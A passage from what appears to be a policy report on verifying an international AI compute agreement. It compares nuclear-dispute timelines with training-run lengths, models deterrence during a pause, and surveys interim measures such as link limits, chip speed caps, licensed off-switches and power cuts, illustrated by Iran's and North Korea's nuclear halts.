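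Governments waited partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment, and many Board members feared that a referral would end Iran's cooperation. The rules allowed the delay because neither the IAEA's statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines non-compliance. The agreements provide for binding arbitration of disputes, except those over possible diversion, but no one has ever used it.

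The Board can vote within weeks once it has enough evidence and support, and most of the delay comes from gathering them. It voted 16 days after the agency's conclusion on Syria and 12 days after the final report on Iran in 2025. Libya admitted to a secret weapons program on December 19, 2003, and opened its sites to inspectors within days. The Board made its finding 82 days after the admission.

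### Would an AI dispute take as long?

In all four disputes, the IAEA was investigating activity that the state had hidden, much of it years earlier. An alarm at a monitored cluster would concern a declared building, recent work and machines that already have sensors attached. If inspectors were at the site and the records were sealed, the parties would have little left to negotiate about access, and re-running the work would take days or weeks instead of the months that laboratories needed. The nuclear cases are a better guide to what would happen if intelligence agencies suspected a secret cluster.

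These long disputes are also a biased sample, showing what to expect from a state that resists. Fisher and Mayhew mention other states that violated their safeguards agreements but weren't reported to the Security Council, apparently because they fixed the problem quickly, cooperated well or had done nothing that worried the Board much. Most AI alarms would probably resemble those cases, caused by a broken sensor or a mislabeled job that the operator could explain within a week.

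Those disputes moved slowly partly because they were not urgent. Syria's reactor had already been destroyed, and the work at Iran's undeclared sites had ended long before the IAEA began asking about it. A government that believed a rival was three weeks from finishing a dangerous model would push much harder for a decision.

The political obstacle could nevertheless be greater. North Korea, Iran and Syria had powerful friends but no veto over the Board. In an AI dispute, the accused state would quite likely be the United States or China. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has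 to make the accusation. This would get inspectors to the site sooner, but the Council would still have to agree on what they had found.

The nuclear record also suggests a way to speed up the ruling. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the Board decided in all six reported cases that the IAEA was unable to verify that no material had been diverted, so it did not have to prove a diversion. That is why North Korea's refusal led to a finding so quickly. An AI agreement could adopt the same test and treat denied access or missing records as grounds for a finding. This would hurt honest operators who lose data by accident, which would certainly happen to some of them with thousands of sensors in service.

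## Whether a finding can arrive in time

Measured from the start of a violation, other states can act in time only if

detection delay + investigation time + response time < breakout time

### Three runs and three inquiries

The table compares three inquiries with the example runs A (10,000 chips), B (100,000 chips) and C (a million chips). The fast inquiry takes a week, which is plausible if inspectors are already at the site with sealed records and a trusted cluster. The second takes 24 days, the Iran deal's timetable for disputed access. The slow inquiry takes 1,137 days, the time from exposure to finding in the first dispute over Iran's enrichment program. Each case assumes that the alarm is raised one day after the run starts. The cells show how much time other states have left to respond, or how late the inquiry ends.

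| Run | Run time | One-week inquiry | 24-day process | 1,137-day dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 days | 5 days late | 22 days late | 3.1 years late |
| B | 29 days | 21 days left | 4 days left | 3.0 years late |
| C | 145 days | 137 days left | 120 days left | 2.7 years late |

Faster sensors would barely change these results. Cutting the detection delay from a day to the three seconds Kimpson measured would gain only a day in each cell. Run A would still end four days before the fast inquiry finished.

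Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has five days to explain itself. A government could therefore start run A, finish it, copy the model and still send its explanation before the deadline.

A fast inquiry would end three weeks before run B finishes, but the 24-day process would end only four days before. That process settles only access, so inspectors would still have to investigate and someone would have to rule on their findings. If the violator stopped at a checkpoint 90% of the way through the run, the 24-day process would leave one day. After a year of algorithmic progress, run B would take about ten days, and even the fast inquiry would leave less than two.

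Only run C is long enough for a slow process to finish before the run does. Under the Iran deal's written timetable, the full sequence of access, dispute and reimposed sanctions takes 89 days, so it would end 55 days before the run did. But even the quickest of the four nuclear disputes, over North Korea's plutonium, took about nine months, almost twice as long as run C.

Governments would also need some of the time left in the table to respond, and they can be slow. In the first Iranian case, 455 days passed between the finding and the first sanctions, and sanctions would not stop a cluster already running. For a run like B, governments would need to agree on and prepare a response before the alarm. Smaller clusters would also help. With 50,000 chips, run B would take 58 days, leaving about a month after the 24-day process.

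### A window that shrinks during a pause

The table treats each run in isolation. A state deciding whether to join a long pause would also want to know how quickly a cheating rival could catch up, and whether there would be time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this problem with a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to respond before the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

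The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. In a simplified version with a constant research speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*

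where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. This is why a follower only six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and that their total computing power doubles every six months. More chips bring diminishing returns, so it takes four times the computing power to double the pace of research. Even so, a secret program launched after a year of compliance starts with twice the research capacity of one launched when the pause began. The table shows the effect on the leader's time to respond.

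| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The gap between the two countries' models is the same in every row, so an observer comparing the models would see a stable pause even though the time available to answer a violation has fallen by more than half. That time would fall even faster without diffusion, because diffusion, unlike the follower's own research, does not grow with the follower's computing power.

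A fixed deadline for detecting cheating therefore becomes obsolete. At the start, a system that finds a violation within ten months gives the leader two months to spare. A year later, the same system would find the violation more than a month after the follower had caught up.

### How a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

Gan next asks how much monitoring would keep each country from cheating. The answer depends on how a government values four outcomes, for which the example uses these numbers:

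| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If monitoring exposes the cheater in time, the other country restarts its own program and both race. The threat to restart is credible because racing (1.0) is better than continuing to wait (0.6). Let *q* be the probability of exposure in time. Cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* on average and complying is worth 2.5, so the two are equal when *q* is about 32%. Above that, a government that cares only about the average result does better by complying.

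Gan treats findings as random events with a steady average rate. An average of one finding every 31 months gives a 32% chance of a finding within 12 months, which does not take much monitoring. As the window shrinks, the rate has to rise to keep the probability at 32%, reaching one every 15 months by month 24.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, which buys at most one finding every 18 months at Gan's assumed price. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, which is the last date at which cooperation holds. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth.

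Some terms would extend this date. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would hold through month 25.5 because complying would be less risky. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start.

### What an investigation does to the window

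The date of 18.9 months assumes that the leader can restart the moment it learns of the violation. Gan calculates that a one-month delay in restarting moves the last date from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to 10.9.

The model has no separate investigation, because every finding in it is true and public as soon as it appears. Adding an inquiry of fixed length would shorten the window for raising the alarm by as much as an equally long delay in restarting. If the follower catches up in ten months, the inquiry takes two months and restarting takes one, the alarm has to be raised within seven months.

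The inquiries from the first table can therefore go into Gan's calculation. The dates marked "about" are interpolations between Gan's published results.

| Investigation plus response | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last date at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| One week | 7.1 | About month 18 |
| 24 days | 7.7 | About month 16 |
| One month | 7.9 | Month 14.8 |
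| Two months | 8.9 | Month 10.9 |
| 89 days | 9.8 | About month 8 |
| More than 5.1 months | More than 12 | Never |

The last row is the 12 months available at the start minus the 6.9 months that deterrence requires. A government that expected every accusation to take as long as the North Korean dispute would have no reason to sign. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be about eight and a half months, slightly less than that dispute took.

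A week of investigation, by contrast, shortens the agreement by only about a month. That is much better than in the first table, where a week was already too long for run A.

### How far to trust these numbers

The model's shrinking window is more robust than its dates, since it follows from growing computing power and a fixed gap. The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. Gan writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values for a country's survival and for strategic control, and warns against reading the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

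Plausible changes to the inputs change the dates considerably. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would be month 10.9. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not start at the assumed cost of monitoring. Two countries with equally capable models have no window under this definition, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. For that case, Gan assumes that a cheater's lead matters only once it reaches a certain size. If that size is 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation holds until month 12.4, but if it is six months, cooperation never starts.

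Whether monitoring can deter cheating also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The example gives a race between both countries a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which that chance is 80%. With a risk that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the leader's threat to join becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4, which leaves a window of about four months for the agreement.

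The model also generously assumes that findings are true, but sensors can raise alarms when nobody has cheated. A leader that restarted after a false alarm would end a pause that was working, so it has to investigate first. Investigation makes findings more reliable but leaves less time for them to help, and the model leaves out this trade-off.

Monitoring with a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time still lets a country that cheats succeed 68% of the time. It deters cheating only because the average result is no better than complying. A leader who cheated because they valued victory more highly or misjudged the odds would probably succeed. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 on the scale of the example, compared with a gain of 1.5 from the agreement. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at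 the start catches a cheater in time only 49% of the time.

### Finishing a run and overtaking a rival

The two calculations can give opposite answers because the first table shows whether other states can act before one training run ends, while Gan's model estimates whether the leader can restart before the follower catches up. Catching up may take several runs and the research between them.

If the follower secretly trains run B at the beginning of the pause and investigators confirm it after 60 days, they are a month too late to stop the run, and the follower has a model it can copy and hide. In Gan's example, however, the leader still has about ten months to restart and stay ahead. Between equal rivals, a response on day 100 could stop run C but still come too late, if the cheater had already gained a decisive advantage from a checkpoint halfway through the run.

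A third possible race is to reach the most advanced level of AI first. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at the scheduled end of the 36-month pause and still reaches that level first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, this violation is not decisive even if nobody responds to it.

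The deadline for a finding depends on what a government fears. If it fears a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control, the danger begins once the model exists, whichever country is ahead, so the deadline is the end of the run or an earlier checkpoint. Gan's later deadline fits a government that mainly fears losing its lead. Gan's remedy would also disappoint supporters of a pause, because the leader responds to the violation by resuming the race.

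A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives a similar result about delay. Two firms can each develop AI at full speed or keep to the slower pace at which safety research advances, and each sees its rival's progress only after a lag. A firm that cheats builds up a lead during the lag and keeps it even if its rival then races too. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a six-month lag gives the cheater a permanent lead of three months' full-speed progress.

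How much the lag in seeing each other's progress matters depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race even if the lag is almost zero. When the risk is high enough, they hold back however long the lag is, because each fears disaster more than it wants the lead. In between, they keep holding back only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. An investigation would lengthen the lag if the honest side kept to the slow pace until it had a finding. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, but suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China.

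### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that monitoring as closely and quickly as possible can backfire, because solving one verification problem can make another worse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them.

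The first problem is espionage, because inspectors who check a cluster could also learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work. AI makes this worse, because software that can detect a hidden training run can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking records. The inspected state cannot know what future software might extract from stored data, so it assumes the worst and hands over less.

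The other side is then less certain and asks for more access. Politicians who oppose the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the fear of espionage. This can happen again each time the technology improves.

Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a calculation by seismologists. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

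The same loop could lengthen an investigation, since secrecy slows each step. A better sensor could shorten the detection delay by hours but add weeks to the inquiry. Daley is just as concerned about timing. He says a system that detects a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." He wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and consequences the parties have agreed on beforehand.

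*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, models a partly parallel case. Two firms decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, waiting to see what the rival does is risky, so both may stop immediately. Faster news makes waiting safer, and each firm then prefers to let the other stop first. Stopping immediately becomes the better choice again only when news travels faster still. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore do harm that a larger improvement would undo. The mechanism differs from Daley's because the firms in this model are not worried about spies.

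The main reply to Daley is that a verification system can be useful without guaranteeing detection. Gan's example requires a 32% chance of timely detection, which several weak methods can reach together. Scher and Thiergart make this point about the mechanisms they reviewed, many of which are inadequate alone. Two independent methods that each have a 20% chance of exposing a violation in time have a 36% chance together. Governments that accepted less than certain detection could demand less access, which would ease the fear of espionage and slow Daley's loop.

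The reply works against opponents who treat any possible evasion as proof that an agreement is worthless. It is less effective against concerns about espionage, because Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the secrets a state might lose. If the fear of losing them made monitoring seem about 75% more expensive to both governments, the example would have no solution even on the first day.

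Deterrence is only one reason to catch cheating early. Baker points out that weak verification tempts states to cheat first because they expect others to cheat, and makes a state that does cheat harder to stop. A 32% chance of detection may discourage a cautious government, but it does little to stop one that has already decided to cheat. If a single finished run could do irreversible harm, other states would need a way to act on an alarm before they were sure what it meant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several steps for ambiguous cases, from mildest to most severe: asking for clarification, investigating one site closely, demanding more intrusive checks there, pausing the cluster and imposing partial penalties.

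## Ways to halt or restrict a cluster during the inquiry

If governments can hold a suspected run back, they no longer have to complete the inquiry within its original schedule. An interim measure does this by temporarily restricting the accused cluster before anyone has decided whether a violation took place. If the measure reduces the run to a fraction *s* of its normal speed and stays in force until other states have responded, the condition for acting in time becomes

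investigation time + response time < remaining run time ÷ *s*

Suppose a monitor flags run B (100,000 chips, 29 days) on day 10, when 19 days of work remain, and the inquiry takes 24 days. At full speed, the run finishes five days before the inquiry does. At a quarter of full speed, the remaining work takes 76 days, so the inquiry ends with 52 days left for a response. If other states needed only 30 days to respond, any speed below 35% of full speed would leave them enough time.

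A slowed run still makes progress, however. In 24 days at quarter speed, run B completes the equivalent of six days' work at full speed. If the accused state then expelled the inspectors and returned to full speed, it would need 13 more days to finish, compared with 19 after a complete halt.

The table applies six measures to the same case, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Measure | Who carries it out | How inspectors confirm it | Time from alarm until run B finishes | Lawful work it interrupts | How it ends |
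|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | Inspectors, with the operator's help | They install the devices themselves | 19 days | Almost none | Inspectors remove the devices |
| Sealed checkpoints | Operator and a neutral body | They check the files against earlier records | 19 days | Almost none | The neutral body returns or destroys the files |
| Link limits | Operator, using approved switches | Visits and cameras | About 5 years | Large-scale training | Operator resets the switches |
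| Quarter speed | Operator, by switching off 75,000 chips | Chip count and power meters | 76 days | Up to three quarters | Operator switches the chips back on |
| Stopping the disputed job | Operator | Sensors and job logs | 19 days plus the length of the halt | Only that job, if it was lawful | Operator resumes from a checkpoint |
| Power-off | Operator, at the main supply | Inspectors on site and meters at zero | 19 days plus the length of the halt | Everything | Operator restores power |

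### Measures that let the run continue

Inspectors could hold some measures in reserve for an alarm, such as extra staff and cameras, tests of the chips' memory, and replaying a larger share of new work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats the memory tests as an optional addition to devices on the network cables, which collect most of the evidence. These measures would not slow the run, but they may shorten the inquiry. If the inquiry took a week instead of 24 days, it would end with 12 days left. New devices cannot show what the chips did before the alarm, so these measures work best when the earlier records are already good.

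The operator could also deposit its latest checkpoint, encrypted, with a neutral body. Investigators could later compare it with the model on the cluster to see whether training had continued. The nearest provision in the MIRI draft is Article IV, which requires a state to give the technical body checkpoints of an approved run on request, including the finished model. But it also forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility, so the operator would have to send the files itself, or the deposit would have to stay in a sealed room on site. A deposit preserves evidence, but the operator keeps its own copies and can continue the run.

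### Limiting the links between chips

Link limits work because training a model and serving users produce different network traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into pods of about 128 chips. Links inside a pod keep their usual speed of 400 gigabits a second or more, while special switches reduce the speed between pods to about one megabit a second.

Scher and Thiergart base that limit on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Training it in the ordinary way would require each pod to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Serving the model to users takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Newer methods let pods train separately for a while and then exchange compressed updates, so they allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, to 13 megabytes a second. One megabit (125 kilobytes) a second is enough for serving users but about 100 times too slow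 for such training. On that estimate, run B's last 19 days of work would take more than five years.

Inspectors can confirm the limit by checking the switches and watching them on camera, without seeing any code or data. They would also have to look for hidden radio links, which a metal enclosure around each pod could block. The main inconvenience is that loading a model at the reduced speed would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest opening the fast link periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these openings to exchange updates, but at Llama's pace each pod would take about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, and the tests cited in their paper went no higher than 500. Inspectors could make cheating harder by opening the fast link only for incoming data.

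The example cluster would have about 780 pods. Fitting them all with switches after the alarm could take longer than the run, so the parties would have to install the switches in advance. Once the switches are in place, the operator can lift the limit quickly after a false alarm, but a state that decides to leave the agreement can lift it just as quickly.

Link limits will become less effective as methods for training over slow connections improve. Another hundredfold reduction in traffic would eliminate the delay. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also describes a proposal from a U.S. Commerce Department consultation to limit chips' communication outside their pod to less than one gigabyte a second. That is up to 8,000 times the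 limit Scher and Thiergart suggest and about 76 times what they think training over slow links requires, so it would probably not delay a violator who used those methods.

### Slowing the cluster, stopping the job or cutting the power

Speed limits have received less attention than the other restrictions. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on the links and four include kill-switches, but only two include limits on the rate or precision of a chip's operations.

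The easiest way to cut the example cluster to a quarter of its speed is to switch off 75,000 of its chips. Inspectors can count idle servers and meter their power supply, whereas a running chip's power draw is a poor guide to how much it computes. The operator would still decide what to run on the remaining 25,000 chips, and a violator could stop its lawful work and use them all for the prohibited run. If that run had been using only a quarter of the cluster, it would not slow down at all. A speed limit therefore works against a run that fills the whole cluster, like run B, but not against one hidden in 1% of it.

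If the inspectors know which job set off the alarm, the operator can stop that job and leave everything else running. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and restrict customers' access to chips, and Ansari rates this kind of control as deployable now. The operator saves a checkpoint before stopping the job, so an innocent developer loses time but very little work.

Making sure that the job stays stopped is harder. The operator could restart it under another name, and the inspectors would have to detect this using the same sensors and logs they are checking in the inquiry. There may also be no identifiable job to stop if the alarm came from a lost signal or unexplained activity.

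Halting only some of the chips may not end a run either. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, presents a training method in which groups of chips work independently while a central program merges updates from whichever groups have sent them. Google designed it to withstand hardware failures. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, the share of the cluster doing useful work rose from 40% with one group to 86% with 16. When a group that dropped out returns, it receives the updates it missed. If inspectors halted half the groups in such a run, the others could continue at about half speed and the halted groups could rejoin later.

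Cutting the power avoids these problems because it doesn't require knowing what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort. Once a state has gathered its chips in monitored facilities, the operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from one point. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the chips draw no power, including from batteries and generators. But a shutdown interrupts every lawful service the cluster provides, so it harms an innocent state much more than any other measure would.

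### What the MIRI draft allows

The MIRI draft has no general article on interim measures. Article XI lets the Executive Council require extra monitoring or restrict a state's AI activities, but only after it has found a violation.

Article VII comes closest to what an inquiry needs. The technical body can restrict the links between chips, the rate at which chips operate and the numerical precision they use. It can also require the operator to power off chips whose use it cannot verify, and inspectors or other approved means must continually confirm that they stay off. The body can act if it doubts what the chips are doing, even if it does not suspect cheating, so it can impose these measures before a finding and without accusing the state.

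In both versions of the text, Article IV allows the technical body to order a pause in a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behavior. The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe to continue. This power is meant for approved runs whose models turn out to be more dangerous than expected. It is poorly suited to a suspected secret run, because the body would first have to know about the run and monitor it. The duty to halt a run discovered above the limits does not help either, because a state that denies having such a run will not halt it.

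Scher and colleagues also give each member of the Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions. The United States or China could therefore cancel an order to power off its own cluster, although other countries could not. Each can prevent the other from starting a declared run by withholding written approval, but cannot keep a suspected run stopped if the other vetoes the order.

### What sets off the pause

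The fastest way to halt a cluster is to do it automatically when an alarm is raised, which in the example preserves all 19 remaining days. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest hardware that could automatically shut down a large cluster once it exceeded a threshold.

How much time honest operators lose to halts depends on the number of false alarms. The stricter alarm rule that Kimpson and colleagues tested gives about one false alarm every 22 months. If each led to a 24-day halt, an honest cluster would lose about 3.5% of its time. Their simpler test gives about three a day, so the cluster would be halted almost all the time.

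Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose tamper-proof caps on the number of operations. Such a cap needs no alarm, but it would need to count only training operations, which a simple counter cannot distinguish from other work. If 100,000 chips share a run of 10²⁴ operations, each performs 10¹⁹. A chip working at the same rate on a permitted job reaches that number in about seven hours.

An order from an international body is slower, but it gives people a chance to dismiss obvious false alarms. Each day of deliberation uses up one of run B's 19 remaining days, and all of run A could be completed in three. If the body's members cannot agree, the run continues.

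The third possibility is to let chips operate only while they have permission, and to make that permission expire. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how to build this into future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control a circuit that the chip cannot work without. The process has four steps:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizing body, probably through the chip's owner.
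2. The body signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a license.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block switches off its circuit.

The operator cannot reuse an old license, because each one is valid for only one random number. Hiding a chip or disconnecting it from the internet does not keep it running either, because the chip stops by itself when the licenses stop coming. Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

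The body would pause a cluster by no longer issuing it licenses. The pause takes effect when the last license runs out, so the delay depends on how much work each license permits. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which gives an honest operator time to restore a broken connection. If licenses lasted a week, run B could continue for up to seven days after the alarm, leaving 12 days, and run A could finish before its license expired. Daily licenses would stop a violator sooner but would also shut down honest operators' clusters after a shorter outage.

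With this trigger, a political deadlock stops the run instead of letting it continue, because the permission expires if the body cannot agree. Petrie suggests dividing control of the keys among several parties, so that a thief would need more than one key. If the United States and China both had to sign every license, either could shut down the other's clusters by refusing, so an accused state would want safeguards against abuse.

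### How ready the hardware is

Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design. With 10,000 blocks, it would take up less than 1% of the area of a chip like the H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with about a billion dollars and no government backing. An AI agreement would have to deal with a state that has physical access to the chips, which is harder to defend against. The keys are also a risk, because the chips would never work again if someone destroyed every copy of them.

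Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for AI agreements and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. On-site inspection can be deployed now, and limits on cluster size that use equipment outside the chips could be ready soon. Off-switches in the chips still need research and development. So does remote slowing or shutdown, which Ansari also considers politively speculative because many states would not accept others being able to disable their chips. Link limits built into the chips are technically speculative.

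The most useful chips for such an inquiry would have limits that inspectors could adjust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. One fixes which chips can communicate at high speed, while the other sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. Inspectors could lower the cap after an alarm and raise it again once they had an explanation.

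H100s already have internal counters for operations and network traffic, and a license could set maximum values for them. However, the manufacturer designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator. Ansari also describes a licensing scheme under which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. The scheme resembles a commercial Intel product that unlocks features for a fee. At that speed, run B's last 19 days of work would take more than five years, but lawful work would slow by the same factor.

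According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and it would take another four years for enough chips with these mechanisms to be in use. If the companies started now, that would be between 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about adding devices to existing chips. They think this could take one or two years if the chips were already tracked, after two to five years of development. In late 2025, they wrote that they knew of no significant progress since the 2024 estimate they relied on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without any such controls will remain in use for a substantial period, even if all new ones have them.

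For the next several years, an interim measure would depend on inspectors in the building watching an operator reset network switches or turn off the power. This requires little new technology, but the accused state has to let the inspectors in and keep cooperating.

### What a pause cannot do

Pausing a cluster does not affect files already copied off-site. By day 10, run B is about a third complete, and the accused state may have copied its latest checkpoint before the halt. If the cluster had already finished an earlier prohibited model, the state could keep using that model too.

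The state could also continue the run somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. If the state took the day-10 checkpoint to a secret site with 10,000 chips, it could finish run B in about 190 days, instead of the 290 it would need to train the model there from scratch. Inspectors who halt a cluster should therefore also secure its storage and outgoing connections, and intelligence agencies have to keep looking for undeclared chips.

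Finally, a halt preserves the remaining run time but does not add to it. If the accused state stops cooperating after the 24-day inquiry, it can load the checkpoint and finish run B in 19 days. Other states' response would have to take effect within those 19 days, though they could have prepared it during the pause. Petrie's design would help because a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a cluster that had been off could not restart without new licenses. With today's chips, inspectors could remove network cables or other parts, but that would delay a restart only until the state replaced them.

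## What past disputes show about accepting a pause

With today's chips, pausing a cluster requires the accused state's cooperation. No state has yet had to decide whether to cooperate, but governments have often asked one another to stop a disputed activity before the dispute was settled. Iran and North Korea agreed to such halts in nuclear disputes. International courts and trade authorities can order them under fixed rules, and in June 2026 the U.S. government imposed something similar on an AI company.

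### Four nuclear halts

Only Iran's first two halts were interim measures in the strict sense, because the IAEA's Board of Governors had not yet found Iran in non-compliance. The Board had found North Korea in non-compliance 18 months before its freeze, and Iran more than eight years before its 2014 halt, but important questions about both countries' past work were still open.

| Halt | What stopped | What other governments offered | How inspectors checked | Duration | Why it ended |
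|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | A working reactor, two unfinished ones and a plutonium separation plant | Two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | Inspectors at the site, seals and cameras | 8 years | The United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment, and the oil stopped |
| Iran, 2003 | Enrichment and, from 2004, building centrifuges | An early end to the dispute at the IAEA, then easier access to technology | Visits, seals and cameras | 7 months | Iran resumed building centrifuges after the IAEA Board criticized it |
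| Iran, 2004 | All work related to enrichment | Talks on trade, technology and security | Visits, seals and cameras | 8½ months | Iran rejected the long-term offer |
| Iran, 2014 | Enrichment above 5% and expansion of its plants | Partial relief from sanctions | Daily visits | 2 years | The 2015 nuclear deal replaced it |

These halts took a long time to arrange. Iran first agreed to a halt 433 days after an opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz, and North Korea agreed to one 619 days after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. By comparison, Run B, the 29-day example run, had 19 days left when its alarm sounded.

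### Iran's voluntary suspension

The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany negotiated the first Iranian halt in Tehran in October 2003. In their joint statement, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, Iran "decided voluntarily to suspend" all enrichment and reprocessing. The ministers recognized Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said that if Iran carried out its promises, the IAEA Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation, which in practice meant keeping the case away from the UN Security Council.

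The statement did not list the activities that had to stop. Iran specified them only on December 29, ten weeks later, according to the IAEA (2004). In February 2004 Iran agreed to widen the suspension, but then told the agency that checks on the additional measures could begin on April 10, after the Iranian New Year holidays. In June the Board criticized Iran's cooperation. Iran said the Europeans had broken their promise to help close the case, and it resumed building centrifuges.

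The second agreement, signed in Paris and reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004), was more precise. Its suspension covers making, importing, assembling, testing and running centrifuges, as well as uranium conversion, which produces the gas they process. In return, the European Union would resume talks on a trade agreement once inspectors had verified the suspension, and the three governments would support opening talks on Iran's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

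The suspension took effect on November 22. Three days later, the IAEA's *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* reported that the agency had verified all of it with one exception. Inspectors had placed essential equipment under seal and camera surveillance. They could work so quickly partly because the text specified what to check and partly because they had been visiting the same plants for more than a year.

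The exception was Iran's request to keep using 20 sets of centrifuge parts for research. Twenty of Iran's early machines would have needed more than 250 years to make enough uranium for a bomb, so the dispute was mainly about principle and know-how. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring*, the demand nearly ended the agreement. Iran dropped it after the Europeans changed the wording of a Board resolution to emphasize that the suspension was voluntary and not legally binding. In *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2004) announced that Iran would let the agency put the 20 sets under surveillance.

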